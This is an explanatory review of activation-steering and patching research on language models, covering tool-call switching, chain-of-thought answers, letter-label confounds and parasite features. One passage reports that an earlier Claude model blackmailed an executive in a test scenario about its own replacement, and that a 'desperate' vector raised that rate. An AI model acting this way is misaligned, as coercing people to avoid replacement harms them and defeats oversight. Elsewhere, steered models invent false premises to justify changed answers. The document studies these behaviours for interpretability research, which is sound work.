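| A = expected, C = taboo | +2: C, "taboo" | −2: A, "expected" | +6: C, "taboo" |

The two edits have exactly the same effect under the first key, so only the second key shows which of them changed the judgement. The layer at which an edit works is also evidence, because a decision has to be in place before the last layers turn it into a word.

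### Switching a tool call

Tool calls are a useful test because they have consequences. When a model writes a tool's name and arguments in a set format, the surrounding software runs the tool. In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change which tool a model calls. Their prompts listed 15 tools, such as get_weather and send_email, followed by a request and the start of the call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name.

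For each tool, they recorded the hidden state at the last prompt token for two example requests. The average of these states is the tool vector, h̄. To switch from tool a to tool b, they added

δ = α(h̄_b − h̄_a)

once, at the last prompt token, and let the model write the rest of the call normally. The main experiment used α = 0.7 and edited the output of the last layer, before the final normalisation. Fifteen tools give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs, and the researchers tested each pair on a request that they had left out of the tool vectors.

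Across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the models named the target tool in 56% to 78% of pairs with steering, and in at most 1% without it. In the three models that Wu and colleagues studied most closely, random vectors of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs at any layer tested.

As α increased, the cosine similarity between the edited state and each tool vector changed smoothly, but the call changed in a single step. In a smaller test that checked only the start of the tool's name, 0% to 50% of calls switched at α = 0.5, depending on the model, and 85% to 100% switched at α = 0.7, across eight models. If a request's state began exactly at a's tool vector, α = 0.5 would move it halfway to b's. Greedy decoding alone would make the call change abruptly, so the abrupt change isn't evidence that the model stores the choice discretely.

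### Why the last layer cannot settle the question

An edit to the last layer's output can change only the first token of the tool's name. No attention block follows that layer to carry the edit to later positions, so the model writes the remaining tokens from the unedited prompt.

Four of the 15 tools have names that begin with "get". If a researcher steers a weather request towards get_news, the edit favours the token "get", which the model was going to write anyway, and the model then completes the name as get_weather. The edit therefore can't switch between two of these four tools, and it can switch a request for any other tool to at most one of them. Each of the other 11 tools can be reached from 14 tools, which gives 154 possible switches. Those 11 tools can also each switch to one "get" tool, which brings the maximum to 165. The three most successful models switched 161 to 163 pairs.

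The high success rate at the last layer therefore shows only that the edit controls the first token. To look for an earlier decision, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment at different depths.

### Steering directions and output directions

At each of eight depths, they rebuilt the tool vectors and compared the steering direction with an output direction, the target's output vector minus the source's, using edits of the same length. They also tested the steering direction after removing its output-aligned part and scaling the remainder back to the original length. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs each edit switched when every tool's name began with a different token. The middle layers shown are those where the steering direction had its largest advantage.

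| Model and layer | Steering direction | Output-aligned part removed | Output direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 108 | 101 | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last | 187 | 1 | 210 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 123 | 103 | 69 | 2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last | 188 | 2 | 210 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 63 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last | 165 | 1 | 210 | 1 |

The collapse at the last layer follows from the flip condition, since an edit perpendicular to the output direction cannot reorder the two tokens under RMSNorm. At the middle layers, the same removal had little effect. Even when the researchers removed the parts of the edit along all 15 tools' output directions, 92% to 100% of the switches remained there, while at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched at the last layer.

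The steering direction had this advantage only in a short stretch of layers. In Gemma, the output direction was ahead three layers later, by 203 pairs to 170. Edits of either kind in very early layers had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues chose the middle layers using the same requests on which they reported results, but the advantage persisted when they held out different requests.

The comparison rules out the simplest explanation, that the steering vector just copies the output weights, but the vector could still raise a word's score in some other way. The raw output vector ignores the later layers, so the gradient of the margin would be a stricter baseline at layer 20. That comparison would also be hard to interpret, because an edit that changed a real decision would have to change the margin too, and so would partly align with the gradient.

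### Patching the choice of tool

Steering might push the model into states that it never enters by itself. To check whether the model's own states differ along the steering direction, Wu and colleagues paired requests that called for different tools, using only requests that had not contributed to that direction. For each pair, they recorded the difference between the model's hidden states at the last prompt token. They then patched in the whole difference, only the part along the steering direction, or only the remainder.

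In Qwen 3 4B at layer 24, the full patch closed 70% of the logit gap between the two tools. The part of the patch along the steering direction closed 52%, and the remainder closed 24%. A random edit of the same length as the steering part closed less than 1%. Across five models, the full patch closed at least a fifth of the gap at 29 layers. At those layers, the part along the steering direction had 30% to 84% of the full patch's effect.

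The steering direction therefore captures part of the real difference between the model's states for different tools, but not all of it. The part of the difference along this direction was longer than the remainder at most of these layers. After adjusting for length, it was still more effective than the remainder at all 29 layers, though by less than 10% at two of them.

Other patches suggest that attention in the middle of the network, at about the depth where steering begins to work, brings information about the request to the last position, where the model writes the tool's name. Replacing the output of one attention block at that position closed 44% of the gap in Gemma at layer 23 and 41% in Qwen at layer 24. In Gemma's first layer, replacing the feed-forward outputs at the words of the request closed 34% of the gap, while the same patch at the last position closed none.

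The arguments that follow the tool's name are weaker evidence of a changed plan than they appear, because the model adapts them to whatever name comes before them. Steering Gemma from a stock-price tool to a search tool changed the argument from the ticker "AAPL" to the query "Apple stock price", but writing the new tool's name into the prompt had much the same effect. With either method, Gemma's arguments fitted the new tool in 70% of cases. The model adapts the arguments even when the result is absurd. For example, a request to translate "hello" into French became a request to play a song called "hello".

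### Similar tools and real APIs

Steering was less reliable when two tools did nearly the same thing. It never switched send_email to send_message in 12 trials across three models. The vectors for such tools are nearly parallel, so their difference contains little that distinguishes them. On MetaTool, a benchmark that offers ten similar tools for each request, steering still switched the tool in 64% to 68% of 995 requests. When pairs of tools were split into thirds by the similarity of their vectors, the rate was 47% to 57% for the most similar third and 67% to 84% for the least similar.

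Steering between real APIs, the interfaces programs use to call other software, was harder still. Wu and colleagues used 15 APIs from ToolBench, three from each of five domains such as finance. In three models, steering between domains moved 25 to 30 of 30 calls to the intended domain but only 8 to 12 to the intended API. A vector built from domain averages gave the same successes and failures, so nothing specific to the API had contributed. Steering between two APIs in the same domain never worked.

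The models may still have had a separate representation of each API. The three names in a domain share their first token, and the test edited the last layer, where an edit cannot affect anything after that token. Results were better for an airline's customer-service tools, which all concern one topic. Among the airline-specific ones, steering produced the exact target name in 52% of pairs in Gemma and 44% in Qwen, so the vectors carry more than the general subject of a request.

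Each of these tests changed a single call. Wu and colleagues have not tested steering in an agent that makes many calls in sequence, where an early switch would alter all of the model's later input.

### Deciding whether to call a tool

Before choosing a tool, a model has to decide whether to use one at all. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) derives a single direction for that decision from prompts with three tools and tests it on six others. Steering against the direction made a tool call less likely for all six. For five of them, the shared direction worked better than one built from the tool's own requests. Steering more strongly along it raised the overall rate of calls while mostly preserving the choice of tool.

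The effect of depth is more informative than transfer to new tools, because a vector that merely changed the score of the token that opens every call would also transfer easily. The paper identifies a middle band of layers in which the edit acts on the decision. Before this band, the relevant representation has not yet formed, and after it the edit acts increasingly on the output scores. Wu and colleagues found much the same sequence for the choice between tools.

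*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that, in five models, adding a vector to the activations strongly suppressed tool calls, while removing the activations' component along that vector (directional ablation) raised them above their normal level. Ablation can remove only what is already there, so the unedited models must have contained some of this component, and it must have been suppressing calls. This is compatible with the account in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), in which the long instructions around a request create a tendency to call a tool and the meaning of the request can suppress it.

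### Answers fixed before written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. If the answer is already fixed when the reasoning begins, an edit to that early answer should affect both the reasoning and the final answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, using five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four subjects, such as whether a sentence about sports was plausible. The prompt listed the answers as options A and B in random order.

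The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reasoning, then took the difference between the mean for questions the model later answered "yes" and the mean for those it answered "no". They used this vector as a probe to predict answers to new questions. Its AUROC was at least 0.988 on the anachronism and social behaviour tasks, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Written reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%, so the models were probably still working out those answers as they wrote.

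A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model has already chosen an answer, because the wording of a question may reveal the likely one. In the tool-calling study, a small text encoder given only the request identified the right tool about as well as the hidden states did. Cox and colleagues therefore also tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models often had an answer ready without it. But later text could override that answer. When they substituted reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake, between 52% and 78% of the answers about anachronisms changed.

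The steering test used questions that the model had answered correctly and added a multiple of the probe vector at every token after the prompt. The control used random vectors of equal length perpendicular to the probe vector. Steering along the probe vector flipped more answers than the control in every model and task, usually by a wide margin. The control's flip rate generally levelled off near 50%, as it would if the edit had damaged the model so much that it was guessing. The difference was greatest in the larger models, where perpendicular edits had less effect.

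The options were in random order, so these flips are harder to explain as a preference for one letter. A vector that favoured "A" would flip only about half of the answers, because the model had already answered A to the others.

### Reasoning written to fit the new answer

One question was whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw. The unsteered model correctly answered no. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In another case, the model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement "Limes is the cheapest."

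Cox and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to classify the reasoning behind flipped answers. In a random sample of 200 classifications, the results were:

| Reasoning behind the wrong answer | Number |
|---|---|
| False premise, but the conclusion follows | 47 |
| True premises, but the conclusion doesn't follow | 40 |
| False premise, and the conclusion doesn't follow | 108 |
| Judged sound, despite the wrong answer | 5 |

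When GPT-5-mini classified the same responses again, 81.5% received the same label.

The invented premises are the best evidence that steering changed something before the final answer, because the false claim about Messi came before the conclusion and supported it. The cases with true premises are weaker evidence, because the edit was still active when the model wrote its answer and may have raised the score of the final letter directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the edit before the answer phrase. More than half of the sampled responses were both false and illogical, which suggests that many flips involved general damage as well as a change of answer.

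The result did not extend to GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The probe still had an AUROC above 0.9 for anachronisms, but steering flipped hardly any more answers than the control on any task. Other reasoning models were easier to steer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted decisions to call a tool from hidden states before the output began, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often justified the new choice in their written reasoning.

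### Steering choices in Claude

Most steering experiments use open-weight models, but Anthropic has steered one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers found vectors for emotion concepts in the model and tested them in a fictional workplace. The model, acting as an email assistant, read messages about a plan to replace it and about an extramarital affair involving one of the executives responsible. According to IT Brief Australia, an earlier, unreleased version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. IT Brief Australia and The Decoder both report that adding the vector for "desperate" increased that rate and adding the one for "calm" reduced it. Steering with positive emotions changed which of two activities the model preferred.

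A vector for desperation doesn't represent a specific action, so it probably didn't cause blackmail just by raising the score of a particular word. It may have changed how the model represented its situation and so affected many later choices, which would be a broader effect than switching one stored decision.

### Reassigning the answer letters

Steering vectors often come from multiple-choice questions, where the answer letter and the judgement can change together. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by keeping each vector fixed and changing the answer key. It uses NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef.

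The vectors were built from prompts in which A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected. With those meanings, a vector from taboo to expected should make the model favour C. If the letters are then reassigned so that A means expected, the same vector should favour A if it changes the model's judgement, but C if it only promotes the letter.

For either interpretation, the effect is the rise in the target's log-probability minus the rise in the source's. The table gives averages for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length.

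| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

Under every new key, steering followed the original letter more than the meaning. In the last two rows, where every letter had a new meaning, steering moved the model slightly away from the intended judgement. If a researcher had tested only the original key, steering would have looked very successful.

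Gao and colleagues also varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect depended more on an option's identifier than on its position, and it was much weaker with the new identifiers. In Mistral 7B, it fell from 4.68 with the original letters to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers, which suggests that much of the effect depended on the particular letters used to build the vector.

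The models were only 47% to 51% accurate on this task, where guessing would give 33%. But the preference for letters remained on the 309 pairs that a model had judged correctly under all six keys, so confusion about the key doesn't explain it.

### Which part of the vector follows the letter

Gao and colleagues used gradients of the logit differences between answer letters to build a subspace with at most 16 dimensions. The part of the steering vector inside this subspace had only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the original letters. The rest of the vector produced 1.0%. Removing the letter-sensitive part did not make the effect of the rest match the answers' meaning any better.

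The source of the activations mattered just as much. The main vectors, taken from the end of the prompt after the options, changed the probability gap between two options by 0.218. Vectors taken from the end of the scenario, before any option letters appeared, changed it by only 0.004.

The effect also depended on depth. Gao and colleagues built vectors at four depths and scaled them to the same length. They reported the effect on the letters and how much it exceeded the effect on the meanings. The last column shows the effect on the meanings, calculated by subtracting the second figure from the first.

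| Depth in the network | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.126 |
| 62.5% | 0.130 | 0.032 |
| 75% | 0.215 | −0.021 |
| 87.5% | 0.160 | −0.048 |

Steering halfway through the network changed the judgement more than the letter, while steering in later layers changed the letter more. The tool-calling experiments showed a similar shift from the middle layers to the end, although they used a different test and had only one model in common, Llama 3.1 8B. The best layer for producing a particular answer may be the wrong one for changing the judgement behind it.

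### When steering followed the meaning

Steering did not always favour the letter over the meaning. In the test that also varied the order and identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the original identifier, by 2.20 to 1.55. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the other three models favoured the letter under all five new keys, but Qwen did not. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether an action is bad, acceptable or good, steering followed the meaning under every new key.

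The choice of layer may explain part of that last result. In Llama and Mistral, Gao and colleagues steered at layer 16 for Social Chemistry 101 but at layer 23 for the other two datasets. The datasets also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the layer mattered.

A vector can also pick up labels other than letters. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that succeed on contradictions almost exactly when they output the label "contradiction", and fail when they output "entailment". A vector from failures to successes therefore also points from "entailment" to "contradiction". It can improve the score on contradictions by overriding the answer, while making the model wrong on entailments it had labeled correctly. The paper suggests balancing the labels before building the vector, or testing it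 on a different logical rule.

Free-form answers don't require the model to choose a letter, and testing them can give different results. Gao and colleagues retested the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues in two Llama 2 models, using language models to rate the free-form answers from 0 to 10. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in free-form answers by 1.11 points. The refusal vector greatly raised the multiple-choice score but produced no clear increase in written refusals.

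Wu and colleagues changed the tool names when testing probes that predict tool calls, but not when testing middle-layer steering. They replaced the names of 14 airline tools with arbitrary tags, then shifted the tags so that every tool had a different one. Probes trained under one assignment of tags predicted the upcoming tool about as accurately under the other. The hidden states therefore contain information about the tool that doesn't depend on its name. Building steering vectors under one assignment and applying them in the middle layers under the other could test whether the vectors act on that information.

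## Does a changed output show that the model uses the edited state?

Suppose a model keeps a running total of 3, and a researcher edits a hidden state to change the total to 5. If the next instruction is "add 2", the model should now answer 7 instead of 5. But an edit that only raises the score of "7" would produce the same answer. Comparing the edit with random edits of equal length can't distinguish these explanations, because raising the score of "7" may also require one particular direction. Changing the next instruction to "double it" can, because a model with an edited total would answer 10, while an edit that only raises the score of "7" would still favour 7.

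Three claims about an edit need separate evidence: that it changes the answer, that the effect is specific to the edit's direction, and that later computation treats the edited value as the state it represents. Most steering and patching experiments test only the first two. To test the third, Shih and colleagues built a task in which every edited state has a known consequence.

### A task with a known state

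They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a list of moves and write down the state after each one. A state consists of two visible bits and an order bit, which depends on the order of the moves. The task has two versions. In the one that uses the symmetries of a square (the mathematical group D8), the rules for two of the moves amount to this:

- T flips the second visible bit.
- Q flips the first visible bit. If the two visible bits were different before the move, Q also flips the order bit.

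The notation 01/0 means a state with visible bits 0 and 1 and order bit 0. Starting from 00/0, T followed by Q leads to 01/0 and then 11/1. The same moves in the opposite order lead to 10/0 and then 11/0. The visible bits end up the same but the order bits differ, so the model can't compute the order bit from the move counts alone. In the other version, which uses the quaternion group Q8, T also flips the order bit if the second visible bit was 1.

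Now suppose the model has made the move T and written the state 01/0. The researchers edit the hidden state at the token for the order bit so that it stands for 01/1, while the written text still shows 01/0. Under the D8 rules, the next state should be:

| Next move | From the original state 01/0 | From the edited state 01/1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 11/1 | 11/0 |
| T | 00/0 | 00/1 |

The same edit should make the next order bit 0 after Q and 1 after T. An edit that pushed the model towards one fixed output could not do both.

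To build the edit, the researchers averaged the hidden states at layer 12 for each of the eight possible states. In this example, they would add

δ = P(μ(01/1) − μ(01/0))

where μ is the average hidden state for a given task state. The matrix P projects onto a 16-dimensional subspace, which they built from differences between averages with opposite order bits. The full hidden state has 3,584 dimensions. In later tests, one dimension was enough for the full effect in Q8 and two were enough in D8.

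### Does the model compute from the edited state?

The next order bit followed from the edited state in 80% of cases in Q8 and 91% in D8, far more often than with the control edits. Replacing the whole hidden state with the average hidden state for the edited state worked no better, so editing the small subspace produced all of the effect available at that token.

In the move-swap control, Shih and colleagues kept the edited state fixed and changed the next move to one that should give the opposite order bit. The model's predictions fitted the actual move more often than the other move, by 57 percentage points in Q8 and 68 points in D8. If the model ignored the move, its predictions would fit both equally often.

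Another possibility is that a hidden state already contains the next answer, since the prompt lists all the moves in advance. To test this, the researchers copied in a real hidden state from another run whose next order bit was the opposite of what the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the other run's continuation in the rest. It was mostly computing a new answer from the copied state, but in the other 10% to 20% of cases it may have used an answer already stored there.

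The main result was stronger in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%, but it depended on training the models to write out the intermediate states. Models with no fine-tuning, or fine-tuned only on final answers, stayed near the 50% expected by chance. A probe could still read the current order bit perfectly from the edited token in all of them, because the bit was written there in the text. The probe's accuracy therefore did not show which models used the bit as the rules require.

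In these tests, the researchers supplied the correct states up to the edit. They also ran a version in which the Qwen models wrote their own states, and kept only the runs that were correct up to the edit. In those runs, the next order bit followed the edit in 66% of cases in Q8 and 90% in D8, and the final answer followed it in 72% of cases in Q8 and 85% in D8. The edit could therefore affect several later steps, though less reliably in Q8.

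The two versions differed in how the model used the bit. In Q8, blocking one attention connection in layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next order bit, removed 94% of the edit's effect. In D8, blocking the same connection removed only 24%, and blocking four connections removed 69%. A variable can occupy one or two dimensions even if the computation that uses it is spread over several layers.

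This result is unusually good evidence that a model uses an edited state. But training explicitly taught these models to write the state at a fixed position and update it, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models keep such variables, or that the usual steering vectors act on them.

### Function vectors

To examine a more typical steering method, Shih and colleagues turned to function vectors, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023. A function vector makes a model perform a task, such as translation, that would normally require examples in the prompt. The method has four steps:

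1. Write prompts with ten examples of the task, such as "dog" with the answer "perro", followed by a new word.
2. Make a shuffled copy of each prompt by exchanging the answers between examples, so that "dog" might now have the answer "gato".
3. Find the attention heads whose average output on the correct prompts, when patched into the shuffled ones, most raises the probability of the right answer.
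4. Add up the average outputs of the best heads at the last token. The sum is the function vector.

A researcher then adds a multiple of this vector to the last token's hidden state in a shuffled prompt.

Shih and colleagues first adapted the method to the Q8 task. The resulting function vectors produced the intended next state in 64% of new cases, not far below the 80% for direct edits of the order bit. But they were 2.2 times as long as the direct edits, and only 6% to 13% of their squared length lay in the 16-dimensional subspace. The two kinds of edit therefore had similar effects on the output but were quite different where they entered the model. This comparison can't rule out that later layers converted the function vector into a change of the order bit.

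### Testing steering against the model's own activations

For ordinary word tasks, no known rule predicts the effect of each edited state. Shih and colleagues therefore tested a weaker idea, that a function vector works by recreating the hidden state the model would have had on a correct prompt. If so, copying that natural state into a shuffled run should also work, and the vector should still work when shortened to the length of the natural difference between the correct and shuffled runs.

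In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English into Spanish. The reference edit replaced the last token's hidden state with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table gives each edit's effect on the margin between the right answer and an alternative, as a share of the reference edit's effect.

| Edit to the last token of a shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
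|---|---|---|
| Natural state at the chosen layer and all later layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural state at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at the length of the natural difference | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen (211 versus 2.7) and 26 times as long in Llama (20 versus 0.8), so it did not work by restoring the natural state at that layer.

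The natural state may have failed because it was patched in too early. The single patch came after block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama, whereas the attention heads that supplied the function vectors were all in layer 13 or later, so the last token's state may have contained little about the task at that point. Later layers also continued to receive information from the shuffled examples after the patch. The reference patch, by contrast, includes the final layer, so it must reproduce the correct prompt's prediction for the first answer token wherever the model stores the task. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the model may represent the task at other positions, across several activations or in later layers.

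They then tested whether the model had converted the vector into a lasting task state by adding the vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the intermediate layers had produced a separate representation of the task, the effect should have survived the subtraction. For all 14 vectors tested, the effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

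In another test, the prompt assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels. When the researchers swapped the labels, unsteered Qwen followed the new assignment in 93% of pairs and unsteered Llama in 70%, but the steering effect did not reverse. The vector was therefore not a general signal for "the correct answer". These experiments covered a handful of tasks, and the comparison with natural states used only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. They show that a vector can steer a model successfully without recreating a natural state, though some steering vectors may still recreate one.

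### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

For most behaviours, researchers don't know what algorithm a model uses. They can propose one and test whether the model responds to edits as the algorithm would. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for such tests.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use two-digit addition as an example. One possible algorithm adds the units, adds the tens and uses a variable to record whether to carry a 1. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64, which gives 91, and 0 for 18 + 11, which gives 29. An interchange intervention takes a variable's value from one input and uses it in the computation for another. If the algorithm computes 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, its answer is 81 instead of 91.

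The researcher then makes the corresponding change in the model by patching the activations that are thought to represent the carry. If the model also answers 81, it agrees with the algorithm on this pair of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs on which they agree. If they agree on every pair, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the model for those interventions.

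The simplest version of the test assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes this assumption. It trains a rotation of the activation space so that swapping one or a few of the rotated coordinates makes the model match the algorithm as often as possible. This swap is a subspace patch along learned directions. Because training selects directions by their effect on the output, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use in that way.

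### How a subspace patch can mislead

Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a tiny network. Its input is a number x, its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

so the output always equals the input. The third entry carries the signal. The first entry registers the input but is disconnected from the output. The second entry is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 in normal use but would affect the output if something changed it.

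We now patch from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, along the direction v̂ = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden states are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), which differ by 4/√2 along v̂. The patch adds (4/√2)v̂ = (2, 2, 0) to the second state. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The patch makes the network behave as if its input had been 5, although it leaves the third entry unchanged. The disconnected entry differs between the two runs, and the patch changes the dormant entry by half of that difference. Patching either entry alone has no effect. Replacing both in full gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, so the effect also disappears when the patch covers the whole plane containing v̂.

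### The misleading direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small. Each block computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by an output matrix to produce a vector of 768. The matrix therefore maps a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions to zero, so many disconnected directions are possible.

The test used sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". According to earlier work, some attention heads produce a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and later "name mover" heads use this signal to find the other name. The patched activations came from a source prompt with "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John". If the patch transfers only the position signal, the name mover heads should attend to the second name in the original sentence, and the model should answer "John".

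Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. For the residual stream, they considered only the weights that determine where three name mover heads attend. The table shows how far each patch reduced the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

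| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Feed-forward direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole feed-forward activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the feed-forward direction's effect depended on a part that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole block even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's trained weights with random ones, they found a direction with a stronger effect, which is evidence against the idea that training had stored the position signal there.

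They found the same pattern when they changed facts in GPT-2 XL, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They expect misleading directions to be common in any feed-forward block that lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Another possible explanation is that the block contains two genuine signals that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one. They consider this less likely, partly because it would require near-perfect cancellation in many blocks.

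### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that the effects Makelov et al. describe reflect how networks represent information across many neurons. Inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later weights ignore, so even a genuine representation may lie partly in those directions.

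To illustrate this, they applied the removal test to the third entry of the tiny network, which does carry the signal. The direction of this entry, (0, 0, 1), overlaps with directions that the output weights (0, 2, 1) ignore, such as (0, −1, 2). Removing everything that the weights ignore from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A patch with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. Just 20% of the effect remains, so the direction fails the test even though it carries the signal.

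However, that result depends on the length of the vector. Makelov and colleagues rescaled each remaining direction to length 1. With that rescaling, the patch moves the output all the way to 5, because (0, 0.4, 0.2) points exactly along the output weights. Rescaling removes the loss completely, whereas Wu and colleagues wrote that it would make the loss larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), so it passes the rescaled test too. The example therefore supports a narrower objection, that the test doesn't distinguish a genuine direction from a misleading one in this network.

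Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is stronger. GPT-2 answers about 92% of these prompts correctly, but patching the feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object that the logit difference can fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure because several components may contribute to one signal.

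The experiments on facts trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

Both groups nevertheless place the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and find little of it in the feed-forward block. Wu and colleagues measured an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the block. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became a co-author of the version that Makelov and colleagues published at the 2024 ICLR conference. The groups disagree mainly about what to call the feed-forward direction and how to rule it out. Low accuracy would be enough to rule out the direction in this case, but a patch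 can also mislead when its accuracy is high.

### Parasite features

A patch could change a model's output as a theory predicts even if the theory is false. For example, someone might propose that a language model uses the subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, writing "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model of English does this, but such a model's hidden states probably contain one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that changes the number of the verb. Sutter and colleagues call these a discriminative direction and a steering direction. If a patch joins them into a parasite feature, exchanging the subject's gender changes the verb, as the false theory predicts.

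In the tiny network, the discriminative direction had no connection to the output and the steering direction was dormant. A parasite feature can occur without either condition. For example, the model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" and use the steering direction whenever a subject is plural. Removing whatever has no effect through later weights therefore won't necessarily expose the problem.

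Let d and s be the discriminative and steering directions, both of length 1 and at right angles. The misleading patch is

new state = h + (d · (h′ − h)) (d + λs)

where h′ comes from the other run. An ordinary subspace patch along d would leave out λs. This extra term converts a difference in gender into movement along the steering direction, and λ sets the rate.

For the patch to work, λ must be large enough to change the output when the genders differ, but small enough to leave it unchanged when they are the same. Suppose feminine subjects have values of 2 to 2.5 along d, and masculine subjects have values of −2.5 to −2. All the subjects are singular, with values of −3 to −2 along s. The model writes a singular verb when the value along s is below −1 and a plural verb when it is above 1.

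A state at −3 has to move by more than 4 to produce a plural verb. The genders differ by at least 4 along d, so λ must be greater than 4/4 = 1. Two subjects of the same gender can differ by up to 0.5 along d, and the state nearest to the singular threshold is 1 away from it, so λ must be less than 1/0.5 = 2 for a same-gender source to leave the output unchanged. With λ = 1.5, a feminine source moves the state of a masculine sentence by at least 6, well into the plural region, while a masculine source moves it by at most 0.75.

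In general, the condition is

(distance from the farthest state to the opposite threshold) / (smallest gap between the classes along d) < λ < (distance from the nearest state to a threshold) / (largest spread within a class along d)

Sutter and colleagues proved that if such a λ exists, an invertible linear map can join the two directions and pass the interchange test on every pair of inputs, even if the directions are unrelated in the model's normal computation. Rotations can also produce parasite features, but under stricter conditions, because a rotation can't amplify the movement along s.

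### Gender agreement and addition

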